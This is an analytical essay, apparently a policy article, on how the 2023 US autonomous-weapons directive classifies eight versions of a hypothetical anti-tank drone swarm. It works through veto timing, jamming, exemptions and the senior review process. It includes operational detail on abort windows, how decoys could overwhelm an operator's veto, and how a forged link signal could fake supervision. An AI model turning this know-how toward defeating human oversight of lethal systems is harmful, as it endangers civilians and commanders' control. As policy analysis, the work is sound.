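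Both versions require a screen that trained operators can readily understand. The 2023 text adds a suggestion for achieving this, which is to show clearly which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. To follow this, a veto swarm's screen would need to make clear that the drone will attack unless the operator cancels. In the Modern War Institute's scenario, the screen requests authorization for a strike, but the drone attacks even if the operator doesn't answer. Such a design would be hard to reconcile with the suggestion. But the directive offers it only as an example of good design, so developers could try to meet the requirement in other ways.

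### Clarification or loosening

Officials presented the revision as routine. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), published by the Department of Defense's news service, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged and quoted an official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". It attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* (2023) also cited its deadlines for reissuing directives.

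Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, also attributed the timing to those deadlines. He told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the revision was partly to help people inside and outside the Pentagon understand the directive in the same way.

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, largely agrees with the officials. In Kahn's view, the main problem was that both campaigners and department leaders had misread the 2012 text, and the revision addressed this with clearer definitions, a flow chart and the working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the new text was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy.

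Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic were concerned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons when, in their view, it should restrict them. They want a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both kinds if senior officials approve, and the Pentagon can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The groups also complain that neither version of the directive defines an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and Human Rights Watch adds that neither specifies who decides.

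Their criticism of the new wording is uneven. They are right that "provide sufficient confidence", which appears six times, is weaker than "ensure", and Scharre also calls it a softer requirement. The revised definition of failure also softens the requirement, since minimizing failures now means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Human Rights Watch objects that for some weapons, never engaging targets would be the right policy.

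The groups also object that the revision deleted several references to loss of control. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon from doing harm. At a briefing for campaign groups, a Pentagon official replied that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

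Some of the deleted passages concerned loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the 2023 text still covers that danger in other words. The groups' objection is stronger for the passages that referred to loss of control more generally. But the word "control" remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which distinguishes consent from a veto by requiring "operator control" over the decision to select targets.

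Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of "unintended engagement" is less convincing. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The group fears that the Pentagon will no longer count unintended harm to civilians when the weapon hits its intended target. But its quotation omits a later part of the definition, which in both versions includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The new wording may leave out some minor accidental damage, but not the serious harm that worries the group. The official said the change was intended to broaden the definition.

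Human Rights Watch credits the revision with some improvements, including the geographic limit. It also thinks the new rules on reviewing modified weapons could address an old complaint that armed drones had not received proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

The group's most relevant criticism for a veto swarm is that the directive deals with weapons aimed at equipment mainly by loosening the rules for them. The group cites the local defense exemption as evidence, but it wrongly describes the exemption as covering semi-autonomous weapons and concedes that it may be legitimate. The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would have been much better evidence, but neither the group nor the department's press release or news article discusses it.

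It is fair to call the new definitions "a clarification", and if anything they make it harder to pass off an autonomous swarm as semi-autonomous. The term fits the exemptions less well. Horowitz told reporters, while explaining the working group's role, that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". Senior officials still make the decisions, but on fewer weapons, because supervised weapons that defend uncrewed ships against materiel targets no longer need their approval.

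## One anti-tank swarm classified under eight designs

A reconnaissance aircraft photographs a column of 14 enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches 40 armed drones against them from 19 kilometers away, and the flight takes another ten minutes. If the swarm attacks unless vetoed, the operator has 20 seconds to cancel each attack. All these numbers are assumptions.

The brigade could give the swarm its orders in several ways, and small differences between them affect whether the swarm needs the senior review. The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for working this out. A weapon avoids the review if an earlier senior approval covers it or if it fits one of the exemptions for semi-autonomous, defensive and non-lethal weapons.

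The table applies the chart to eight versions of the swarm, assuming that no earlier approval covers any of them.

| Version of the swarm | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator picks each tank | Semi-autonomous | No |
| 2. The operator picks that formation | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drones attack only those tanks |
| 3. The operator orders attacks on any tank of one type in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
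| 4. As 3, but the operator must consent to each attack | Semi-autonomous | No, if the swarm has no autonomous mode |
| 5. As 3, but the operator can veto each attack | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if a cancel command works in time | Yes |
| 6. As 5, with the radio link jammed | Autonomous, and operator-supervised only if the drones break off | Yes |
| 7. As 5, but defending a convoy under attack | Autonomous, and operator-supervised on the same conditions | No, if it is operator-supervised and the defense counts as interception |
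| 8. As 5, but against infantry | Autonomous, and operator-supervised on the same conditions | Yes |

These are interpretations of the 2023 text, not official rulings.

### When the operator chooses the tanks

In version 1, the operator could mark all 14 tanks on the aerial photograph before launch. But the photograph is 30 minutes old by the time the drones arrive, and the tanks may have driven several kilometers. It is therefore hard to imagine a procedure that would make the drones likely to find only the selected tanks, as the rule for "fire and forget" missiles requires.

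The operator can avoid this problem by picking the tanks from live video when the drones arrive. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target, worked in a similar way. Operators mostly flew it by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, when its guidance software could follow the target they had chosen even without a radio link.

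In version 2, the operator picks the column as a whole, and the drones divide the tanks among themselves. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, considers this kind of attack semi-autonomous. Once a human approves an attack on a specific group, he writes, the weapon can destroy any target in the group on its own and still count as semi-autonomous. He was interpreting the 2012 text, but the 2023 definition of a specific target group supports his reading, since it gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example.

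Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks an armored vehicle by itself. The skeets strike within seconds, so Work argues that requiring a human to approve or abort each attack would take 40 operators. That argument is weaker for the 40 drones, which can circle while an operator decides.

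The drones also have much more opportunity to attack the wrong target. Work puts the best coverage of one CBU-105 at 1,500 by 500 feet, and the skeets have no time to leave that area. The drones can search for many minutes, and there are 26 more of them than there are tanks in the column. They are not allowed to attack a fifteenth tank on a nearby road, even if it is the same model and they have already destroyed the other 14, because it was not in the column the operator selected.

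### A formation that scatters before the drones arrive

This rule is much harder to apply in Noah Tan's scenario in Just Security, where the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives and the column the operator selected no longer exists. In Tan's view, hunting for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even if the drones stayed inside the area the brigade assigned to them. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack was responsible if the drones then violated the law of war.

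The Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had a similar problem in the 1980s. According to Work, crews fired it at a ship's estimated position, and if it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The same method gives a rough estimate of where the tanks could be. At an assumed cross-country speed of 20 kilometers per hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of their old position after 30 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers.

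Suppose six other enemy tanks of the same model were already in the circle. The drones can recognize the model, but they can't tell which tanks were in the photograph. If they attack 14 of the 20 at random, on average about four will be tanks the operator never selected. The swarm's category depends on who selected the targets, and the software selected those four. The commander may not mind, since all 20 tanks belong to the enemy, but that doesn't affect the category.

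Whether the scattered tanks are still the selected group therefore depends mainly on whether anyone tracked them. If the reconnaissance aircraft followed each tank and sent the tank's position to the swarm, the drones would still be attacking the tanks the operator picked, however far apart they were. The same is probably true if the whole column moved 300 meters into a wood and no other tanks were nearby. If the drones lost track of the tanks and now recognize them only by model, the swarm is in practice attacking any tank of that model in the area.

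Work's classification supports the same conclusion. He classifies the Tomahawk missile as autonomous, although its crew had a particular ship in mind, and groups it with weapons that search an area for "imprecisely located groups or classes of targets". He admits that this category isn't in the directive. The directive also doesn't explain how far apart targets can be and still count as a group. Tan wants the Pentagon to add that explanation.

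Designers can avoid most of the difficulty by making the swarm report back. If the drones reach the road and find no column, they can send pictures of the tanks they do find and let the operator choose again, which keeps the swarm semi-autonomous. If they are designed to choose and attack tanks on their own, the swarm has a built-in autonomous mode and needs the senior review, even if everyone hopes the tanks will stay together.

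### Any tank of one type in an area

In version 3, the operator orders the swarm to destroy every tank of one model inside a box on the map during the next 40 minutes. The limits on area and time help the swarm comply with the directive's general rules, but they don't make it semi-autonomous, because the software selects the tanks. The operator has selected only a type of target, not a particular tank or column.

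Work describes a similar weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which the Pentagon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched the signatures in its target library. Its search area was about half the size of the circle in which the scattered tanks could be hiding. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

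According to Work, a radio link to an operator could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. Versions 4 and 5 of the swarm have such a link and use it in different ways.

Version 4 is a consent scheme, so the swarm is semi-autonomous even though the original order covered a whole type of tank. This classification holds only if the operator approves particular tanks. An operator who approves six tanks on the screen with one click has arguably still selected each of them. If the click instead approved every tank the drones found in the next five minutes, the swarm would be version 3 again, because the operator would be approving targets that nobody had yet seen.

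Version 5 is a veto scheme, so the swarm is autonomous. It also uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, so the answer to every question on the flow chart is no and the swarm needs the senior review.

### The rule on modes

Consent and a veto could differ by a single software setting. A developer might build one swarm with both, tell the Army to use consent, and ask to skip the senior review. The 2023 directive prevents this, because a semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption from that review if it has any mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

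Whether the swarm needs the review depends on how the department intends it to work, even if a unit uses it differently. If its makers included a veto mode for later use, the swarm needed the review even if the brigade flies it on 50 missions and an operator approves every attack. A local order to keep the setting on consent doesn't remove the requirement, because a different commander could reverse the order in seconds during a battle. Without the review, officials would have had no chance to check how the swarm behaves in veto mode, which is the mode that worries them.

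The developer could remove the veto mode. The swarm would then be exempt, and the department would have to document why. If a later software update added a veto mode for attacking tanks, the swarm would need the review, because the directive covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The 2012 rule that commanders may not make such changes without approval still applies.

The rule is weaker where drones have the ability to attack without approval but nobody has declared it as a mode, as may be true of Anduril's Altius. The directive doesn't require a review just because a small software change would let them do so. A reviewer would have to look for evidence of intent, such as a menu option, a chapter in the training manual or a line in the contract. The directive doesn't specify what evidence is enough.

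Suppose a swarm hunts tanks only with an operator's consent, and its only autonomous mode is defending a convoy, subject to a human veto. Read literally, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover the hunting, because the swarm also has an autonomous mode. The defensive exemption doesn't cover the hunting either. On that reading the swarm needs the review, even though neither use would need it on its own.

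A more practical reading judges each mode separately and exempts the swarm if every mode qualifies for some exemption. The flow chart seems to support this reading, because a yes to the question about defensive weapons ends the inquiry. Scharre names Aegis and Patriot as weapons with several modes at different levels of autonomy, and it would be odd if their ordinary consent modes brought them into the review. But this reading isn't explicit in the text, so a developer would be wise to ask the directive's working group.

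### Whether a cancel command arrives in time

Version 5 needs the senior review whether or not it is operator-supervised. That status still matters because it could exempt the same design when it defends a convoy. To qualify as operator-supervised, the swarm must let operators stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. Whether they can do so depends partly on physical limits, such as radio delay, the length of the drone's dive, and how late the drone can still break off.

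Published figures for real drones give plausible values for these:

- **Link delay: one second each way.** Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1 second for drones that pilots control beyond line of sight. The delay affects the picture on its way to the operator and the command on its way back. One second is a cautious assumption, since those signals usually travel through satellites and ground networks, and a direct radio link over 19 kilometers would probably be faster.
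- **Final dive: 20 seconds.** AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* lists a sprint speed of 185 kilometers per hour for the company's anti-armor drone. At that speed, a dive from about one kilometer away takes roughly 20 seconds.
- **Last point of abort: four seconds before impact.** GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade* reproduces US Army requirements from January 2022 for a small flying missile. An operator had to be able to call off an attack four seconds before impact, and the missile had to disarm itself automatically.

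A drone moving at 185 kilometers per hour is about 200 meters from the tank four seconds before impact. The automatic disarming is important because a drone that turns away so late may still crash nearby. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported on the same Army program and listed abort, redirect and disarm among the controls the operator needed.

The result also depends on when the 20-second window opens. The drone might circle until the window closes and then dive, or it might start diving as soon as it announces the attack. Times in the table start when the drone sends its announcement, and in every row the picture reaches the operator one second later.

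| Design of the veto | Dive begins | Impact | Latest useful press of the cancel button | Time the operator has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone circles for 20 seconds and still accepts a cancel command while diving | 20 s | 40 s | 35 s | 34 s |
| The drone circles for 20 seconds and ignores commands once it dives | 20 s | 40 s | 19 s | 18 s |
| The drone dives at once | 0 s | 20 s | 15 s | 14 s |

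If the drone accepts commands while diving, the operator's time is the waiting time plus the dive time, minus the last point of abort and two link delays. For the drone that circles first, that is 20 + 20 − 4 − 2 = 34 seconds. All three designs could show the same 20-second countdown, although the operator has more than twice as long in the best design as in the worst. If the drone dives at once, the button does nothing during the last five seconds of the countdown, and the operator may not know it.

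A faster link would help only a little. Cutting the delay from one second to a quarter of a second gives the operator another second and a half. The length of the dive matters more. Suppose a drone comes over a ridge, detects a tank 250 meters away and dives at once. It hits the tank after about five seconds. The last point of abort comes about one second after the announcement, just as the picture reaches the screen, so no operator could react in time to stop the drone.

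The drone that circles first and can receive a veto during its dive therefore passes the physical test for a single attack. The Switchblade suggests that this is achievable. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) carries the maker's statement that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". But the same statement says that a human must first arm the weapon. Cancellation on the Switchblade is thus an extra safeguard after a human has consented, while in version 5 it is the only safeguard.

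Stopping a swarm also differs from stopping one attack. Suppose the drones use the best design in the table, but their software mistakes combine harvesters for tanks, and a drone announces a new target every five seconds. The operator believes the labels and notices the mistake only when video of the first explosion arrives, 41 seconds after the first announcement. The operator takes five seconds to understand the video and press a button that stops the whole swarm, and the command reaches the drones at 47 seconds.

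By then, drones have already hit two harvesters, at 40 and 45 seconds. A third drone passed its last point of abort at 46 seconds and will hit at 50, but the one due at 55 can still stop. Three harvesters are lost, even though the link worked and the operator reacted quickly. Without a button for the whole swarm, the operator would also have to cancel seven more announced attacks one at a time. If the drones had announced targets every 15 seconds, they would have hit only one harvester before the stop command took effect.

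The directive doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable. Hitting three wrecks or decoys by mistake would have wasted little more than three drones, but even one strike on a harvester with a driver would be very hard to call acceptable. A serious test would therefore have to consider how fast the swarm can make mistakes and what else is in the search area, as well as whether the cancel button works.

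On these assumptions, version 5 can reasonably be called operator-supervised if the drones circle before diving, accept late commands, obey a single stop command, and space out their attacks. The case is weak if they dive immediately from close range. The definition depends on what the design allows an operator to do, so the category doesn't change if the operator looks away. Whether one person can judge so many pictures is a separate question about human judgment.

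### When jamming cuts the link

Version 6 is the same weapon as version 5, but the enemy has jammed the radio, so the operator can neither see announcements nor cancel attacks. Jamming does not change the swarm's category, which depends on how its designers meant it to behave when jammed.

Suppose 12 drones have already struck when the jamming starts. Three more are diving and are three, nine and 15 seconds from impact. Five are circling during their countdowns, and the other 20 are still searching. The operator's station sends each drone a signal every second, and a drone treats the link as lost after three seconds without receiving one.

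If the designers made the drones abort when jammed, only the drone three seconds from impact hits its target, because it has no time to detect the jamming and break off. The other two diving drones detect the jamming after three seconds, while they are still more than four seconds from impact, and break off. The five circling drones cancel their attacks, and the 20 searching drones do not attack.

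If the designers made the drones proceed when jammed, all eight attacks in progress go ahead. The 20 searching drones keep looking. For each tank they find, they run a countdown that nobody sees and attack when it ends. As many as 28 attacks could follow the jamming, restricted only by the number of tanks and the swarm's time and area limits.

The signal has to come from the operator. If a drone checks only that its own transmitter works, the enemy could block the cancel commands without the drone detecting it. Even if the drone checks for the operator's signal, an attack goes ahead if jamming starts less than seven seconds before impact, because the drone needs three seconds to detect the jamming and has to break off at least four seconds before impact.

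If the drones break off when they lose the link, an enemy with a good jammer could stop the whole swarm. This is less of a problem if they can circle and try again when the link returns. AeroVironment advertises that its current anti-armor drone can both cancel an attack and attack again, so the combination is plausible. But a drone with 50 minutes of endurance can circle only for a limited time, and the tanks may leave while it does.

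As under the 2012 text, the version that proceeds would be hard to classify as operator-supervised. The version that aborts fits the category much better, although a strict reader could object that the drone intervenes rather than the operator. That objection seems too literal, because automatic abort limits the damage as the definition requires.

A swarm that hunts tanks needs the senior review in both versions. If the swarm defends a convoy instead, the choice between aborting and proceeding can determine whether it needs that review, because the exemption that could apply covers only operator-supervised weapons.

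### Defending a convoy under attack

In version 7, the same drones protect a convoy of crewed trucks from an attack by the 14 tanks. The tanks are equipment, and the drones can defend the convoy from a distance because the 2023 exemption covers networked defense. It is harder to meet the requirements that the defense be local and that the drones "intercept" a time-critical or saturation attack.

These drones attack the tanks themselves, which is less clearly interception than stopping their shells would be. If the tanks are charging the convoy, they resemble the aircraft in an air raid, which existing air defenses intercept under the same rule. If they are firing from a ridge several kilometers away, hitting them looks more like attacking the enemy's launchers. The table's "no" is therefore easiest to justify for tanks closing in on the convoy. Drones that chased retreating tanks for 10 kilometers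 would be hard to describe as local defense.

The convoy may lose trucks while the drones circle during the 20-second window. The designers could shorten the window to five seconds and still give the operator time to intervene if the drones accept commands during their 20-second dive. The operator would then have 5 + 20 − 4 − 2 = 19 seconds, one second more than with a 20-second window and drones that ignore commands once they dive.

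If nobody is on board the trucks, a supervised swarm that hits tanks firing from the ridge would probably be exempt from senior approval, because the exemption for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles doesn't require interception or a time-critical attack. If the trucks have drivers, the same attack by the same drones may need approval from three senior officials.

The exemption also depends on the swarm's intended use. If the Army buys the drones both to defend convoys and to hunt tanks under a human veto, the tank-hunting use needs the review.

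### Attacking infantry

Version 8 looks for enemy soldiers. It otherwise works like version 5, with the same announcement and countdown, so it is autonomous and needs the senior review. The change of target matters more in defense. If soldiers on foot had attacked the convoy, the swarm would have needed the review however urgent the threat, because both exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only attacks on equipment.

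An existing approval for hunting tanks would probably not cover targeting people. The directive requires a new review when a modified weapon's intended targets differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved. Changing from tanks to people is a very clear case of this, even if the technical change is small. The same drone might need only a different setting, since AeroVironment advertises target recognition that can classify people as well as vehicles.

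The distinction between selecting equipment and selecting people can also become less clear during an attack. A drone that dives on a tank has selected equipment even if soldiers are riding on it, but if the crew climbs out and runs, a drone that follows them has selected people. To limit the swarm to tanks, designers would have to make it stay with the vehicle or break off the attack.

A swarm that finds soldiers and waits for an operator to approve each attack is semi-autonomous. If it has no autonomous mode, it can go through ordinary procurement without the senior review. This exemption applies whether the targets are people or equipment.

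## The senior review an offensive veto swarm must pass

A swarm that hunts any tank of one type, subject to a human veto, fits none of the exemptions from senior review in the 2023 directive. Suppose the Army wants to buy one and chooses the best of the veto designs compared above. Each drone announces an attack, circles for 20 seconds, dives for another 20, and accepts a cancel command until four seconds before impact. The Army would need six approvals from four officials.

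### Two rounds of approval

Before formal development, the swarm needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman, and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. In 2012 the same three officials gave both approvals, because one under secretary ran both research and acquisition. The Pentagon split that office in 2018, as Breaking Defense notes.

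For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the weapon. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover earlier science and technology work, so the Army could fly experimental veto swarms on a test range for years before needing these officials' approval.

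Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Calling the drones prototypes would not help the Army avoid the second round, because the definition includes prototypes that go into operational use.

The directive requires both rounds of review for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This suggests that a swarm a company has already developed with its own money might need only the second round. The officials would then first see the design when it was expensive to change.

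The Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles it. The directive sets no deadline for an answer. All three officials in a round must approve, so, as in a consent scheme, the program cannot go ahead if one of them stays silent.

Each round of review has seven criteria. The 2012 text had five for the first round and six for the second. The revision added a criterion on AI principles to both rounds and one on risks to non-targets to the first.

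| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to limits that match their intentions, or else stops or asks | No separate criterion |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate criterion |
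| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and a monitoring system looks for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate criterion | Operators and commanders have them and use them |
| Operator interface | No separate criterion | Trained operators can readily understand it |
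| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

### Before formal development

At this stage the Army has a design and a plan for using the swarm. Under the 2023 text, reviewers check whether the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The Army can therefore cite decisions people make before launch, such as where the drones may search and for how long, as well as the cancel button.

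The Army would still need to show that an operator could use the veto button in time. In the chosen design, the operator has 34 seconds after a picture arrives. If each picture takes ten seconds to check, one operator can check three tanks announced at once, but not 14. The Army could limit the swarm to three countdowns at a time or assign five operators. The directive sets no minimum window and no maximum number of announcements per operator, so the reviewing officials would have to decide whether either change was enough.

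The limits on time and area must account for the 40 seconds between an attack's announcement and its impact. If the commander allows 40 minutes, a drone that announces an attack at 39 minutes and 30 seconds hits ten seconds too late, so the software would have to stop announcing attacks at 39 minutes and 20 seconds. A tank moving at 20 kilometers per hour covers about 220 meters in 40 seconds, so it could leave the permitted area before the drone hits it. The drone could keep checking the tank's position and break off, but the tank could still travel another 22 meters in the final four seconds, when the drone can no longer abort.

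A drone also has to track its own position. If jamming disrupts satellite navigation, the Army would need to show that the drone can navigate another way or detect that it can't and break off.

A drone that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input". A second countdown would probably not be enough, because an operator who doesn't respond has given no input. On this reading, even a veto swarm needs the operator's consent to continue an attack beyond its limits. If the radio link is down, the drone cannot get that consent and must end the engagement.

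The criterion on non-targets covers people and objects the swarm is not supposed to attack. The Army's evidence would depend heavily on where it plans to use the drones. Suppose the software recognizes 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In a box with 14 tanks and 200 other vehicles, it would announce about 13 tanks and two other vehicles. If the box held 2,000 other vehicles, it would announce about 20 of them along with the 13 tanks, so most of its announcements would be wrong. Even if operators canceled 80 percent of those mistakes, the drones would attack about four vehicles that are not tanks.

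The same swarm might therefore be acceptable in a desert and unacceptable near a busy road. The officials must consider the design together with the Army's plan for using it. The directive requires only that the design and the plan account for risks to non-targets in a way that fits the commander's and operator's intent, and it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The design therefore has to reduce the risk that an operator fails to notice a false target, and the Army's safety case has to cover that risk. The Army would also want to show that one command stops the whole swarm and that the drones break off when they lose the link to the operator. If the drones confirm that link with a regular signal, the signal needs protection against forgery. An enemy who could imitate it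 while blocking cancel commands would make the drones behave as if someone were still supervising them.

At this point, the Army needs only plans for testing and for meeting the Pentagon's five AI principles, two of which apply directly to the veto. The "traceable" principle would require records that investigators can audit, ideally including whether the operator opened a picture before the countdown ended. The "governable" principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

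The last requirement is a preliminary legal review, in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel. The United States has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two Army officers, gives the three main questions: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a prohibited category.

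An ordinary anti-tank warhead is unlikely to raise much difficulty under the first or third question. The lawyers would probably spend most of their time on whether the swarm can direct its attacks at tanks in the conditions the Army expects. None of the questions is about a veto, but lawyers who clear a weapon can also recommend restrictions on its use. They might recommend a minimum veto window or a rule that commanders keep the swarm away from towns.

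### Before fielding

In the second round, the officials must verify that demonstrations have shown commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the swarm. The Army could have trained operators supervise realistic missions in which some announcements are deliberately wrong, and count how many of those the operators cancel in time. To be 95 percent confident that operators miss fewer than one mistake in 100, testers would need them to cancel about 300 independent wrong announcements without a miss. Testers would also have to vary the pace, because an operator who catches every mistake at one announcement a minute may miss many at one every five seconds.

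The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers much of this. It calls for measures of accuracy, response time and workload, as well as cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together "are not yet comprehensive or mature". That is a serious weakness for a veto swarm, because the operator is the last check on the software's mistakes.

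The tests also have to include realistic enemy countermeasures. The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tires on its tanks and friendly sensors stopped recognizing them. This could make the swarm useless but not dangerous. It might become dangerous if developers responded by loosening the software's criteria for identifying a tank and it began to accept farm vehicles as well.

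An enemy could use decoys to overwhelm the operator's veto. Suppose it sets out 20 inflatable tanks and the drones announce them all at once. The operator would need 200 seconds to check them at ten seconds each, but has only 34. If the drones also announce a vehicle with civilians inside, the operator may not get to it before a drone attacks. Tests that present one clear target at a time would not reveal this problem.

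Developers could also tune the software to do well on tests they have seen. The testing manual therefore requires test data that developers never receive, including examples unlike those in the training data. This helps, but the guidebook warns that "black box" components, whose workings testers can't inspect, lead to unknown performance in scenarios nobody has tested.

The manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. If a swarm's drones learned to coordinate that way, the directive would still require rigorous tests, but the manual would provide no procedures for that part of the software.

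The interface criterion requires clear feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A 20-second countdown is misleading in the chosen design, because the operator can still cancel for 15 seconds after it ends. A better screen would count down to the last moment when cancelling can still work, show which drones are circling and which are diving, and confirm when a drone has received a cancel command. With a one-second delay each way, that confirmation takes at least two seconds, so an operator who cancels at the last moment won't know immediately whether it worked.

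Operators and commanders also need training and doctrine that explain these limits. Otherwise, an operator might assume that the cancel button works until impact, or that a drone will always turn back if it loses its link.

The Army also needs a monitoring system for once the swarm is in use, which would detect, for example, that the drones were flying over a different landscape from the one in the tests. It must also have shown that developers can reprogram the swarm fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The officials have to verify that the swarm's use will follow the AI principles and that lawyers have completed a legal review, for which the lawyers can this time examine test results instead of a design.

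### When a changed swarm needs another review

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive lists five kinds of change, which for this swarm might look like this:

- **Algorithms:** a new recognition program identifies tanks by their heat instead of their shape.
- **Missions:** a swarm for short raids becomes one that patrols a border for weeks.
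- **Environments:** the Army adapts a swarm for open farmland to work in towns.
- **Target sets:** the drones start attacking fuel trucks as well as tanks.
- **Expected countermeasures:** an enemy that relied on camouflage starts sending false navigation signals.

If the change is substantial enough, the modified swarm must go through both rounds of review again. A small correction to the map display would not require this. Cases in between are harder to decide, and much depends on how broadly the officials wrote the first approval.

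The list doesn't mention changes to human supervision. Suppose the Army cuts the circling time from 20 seconds to five. The operator's time falls from 34 seconds to 19, enough to check one picture instead of three. It seems better to treat the countdown as part of the swarm's algorithms, since the change undermines the evidence on human judgment, but the Army could call it a change of settings. The officials could avoid this dispute by specifying the operator's time in their approval.

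Retraining is harder to deal with because it may happen often. If an enemy puts tires on its tanks, the Army might want to retrain the recognition software on new pictures within hours. The swarm's mission and targets would stay the same, and perhaps only a few thousand pictures would be new. Yet Wood and Hamilton write that small changes to a dataset or training process can change a model's behavior significantly, in ways that are hard to work out. According to the testing manual, even training on the same data more than once can produce different models.

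Under the directive, the Army has to show before fielding that it can reprogram the swarm quickly, but each new version may no longer be covered by the old approval. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and a full test takes six weeks, so the camouflage changes three times before testers finish with one version. The Army must then use outdated software, cut the testing short, or argue that retraining is too minor to need a new review.

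Even if retraining doesn't require review by the three officials, it can still require other checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Under the Army's own rule on legal reviews, the original legal opinion no longer holds if soldiers modify a weapon and substantially change its intended use or expected effects.

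Wood and Hamilton propose reviewing weapons continuously during development. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could consult them when they wanted. The proposal covers legal reviews and testing as well as the senior review, since all three use much of the same evidence. Wood and Hamilton argue that if review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, officials fall behind the technology, and the company must redo every version built on any defect the review finds.

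An adviser on a veto swarm might notice early that a drone that dives immediately makes the operator's veto button useless for the last five seconds of the countdown. Fixing that in a first design would be much cheaper than in 40 finished drones. The directive already requires a review before formal development, so its process isn't quite the single review at the end that Wood and Hamilton criticize. But years may pass between the two reviews, and advisers could be useful during that time.

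It is less clear how much the advisers would help once the swarm is in use. Someone still has to test each retrained model, and Wood and Hamilton accept that cutting bureaucracy can't remove that difficulty. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company in a hurry could ignore the advisers. Advisers who helped shape a design may also be slow to see its faults. Their advice could improve the evidence that reaches the three officials, but it couldn't replace an independent test.

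For legal reviews, the Lieber Institute article suggests reviewing a base system centrally and letting lawyers in the theater of war review modifications. It also suggests defining substantial modifications more strictly. Without new rules, the officials in the senior review could similarly approve retraining in advance, provided that the targets stayed the same and each new model passed a fixed set of tests. The directive doesn't describe such an approval, but it doesn't seem to rule one out.

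### Advice, command and waivers

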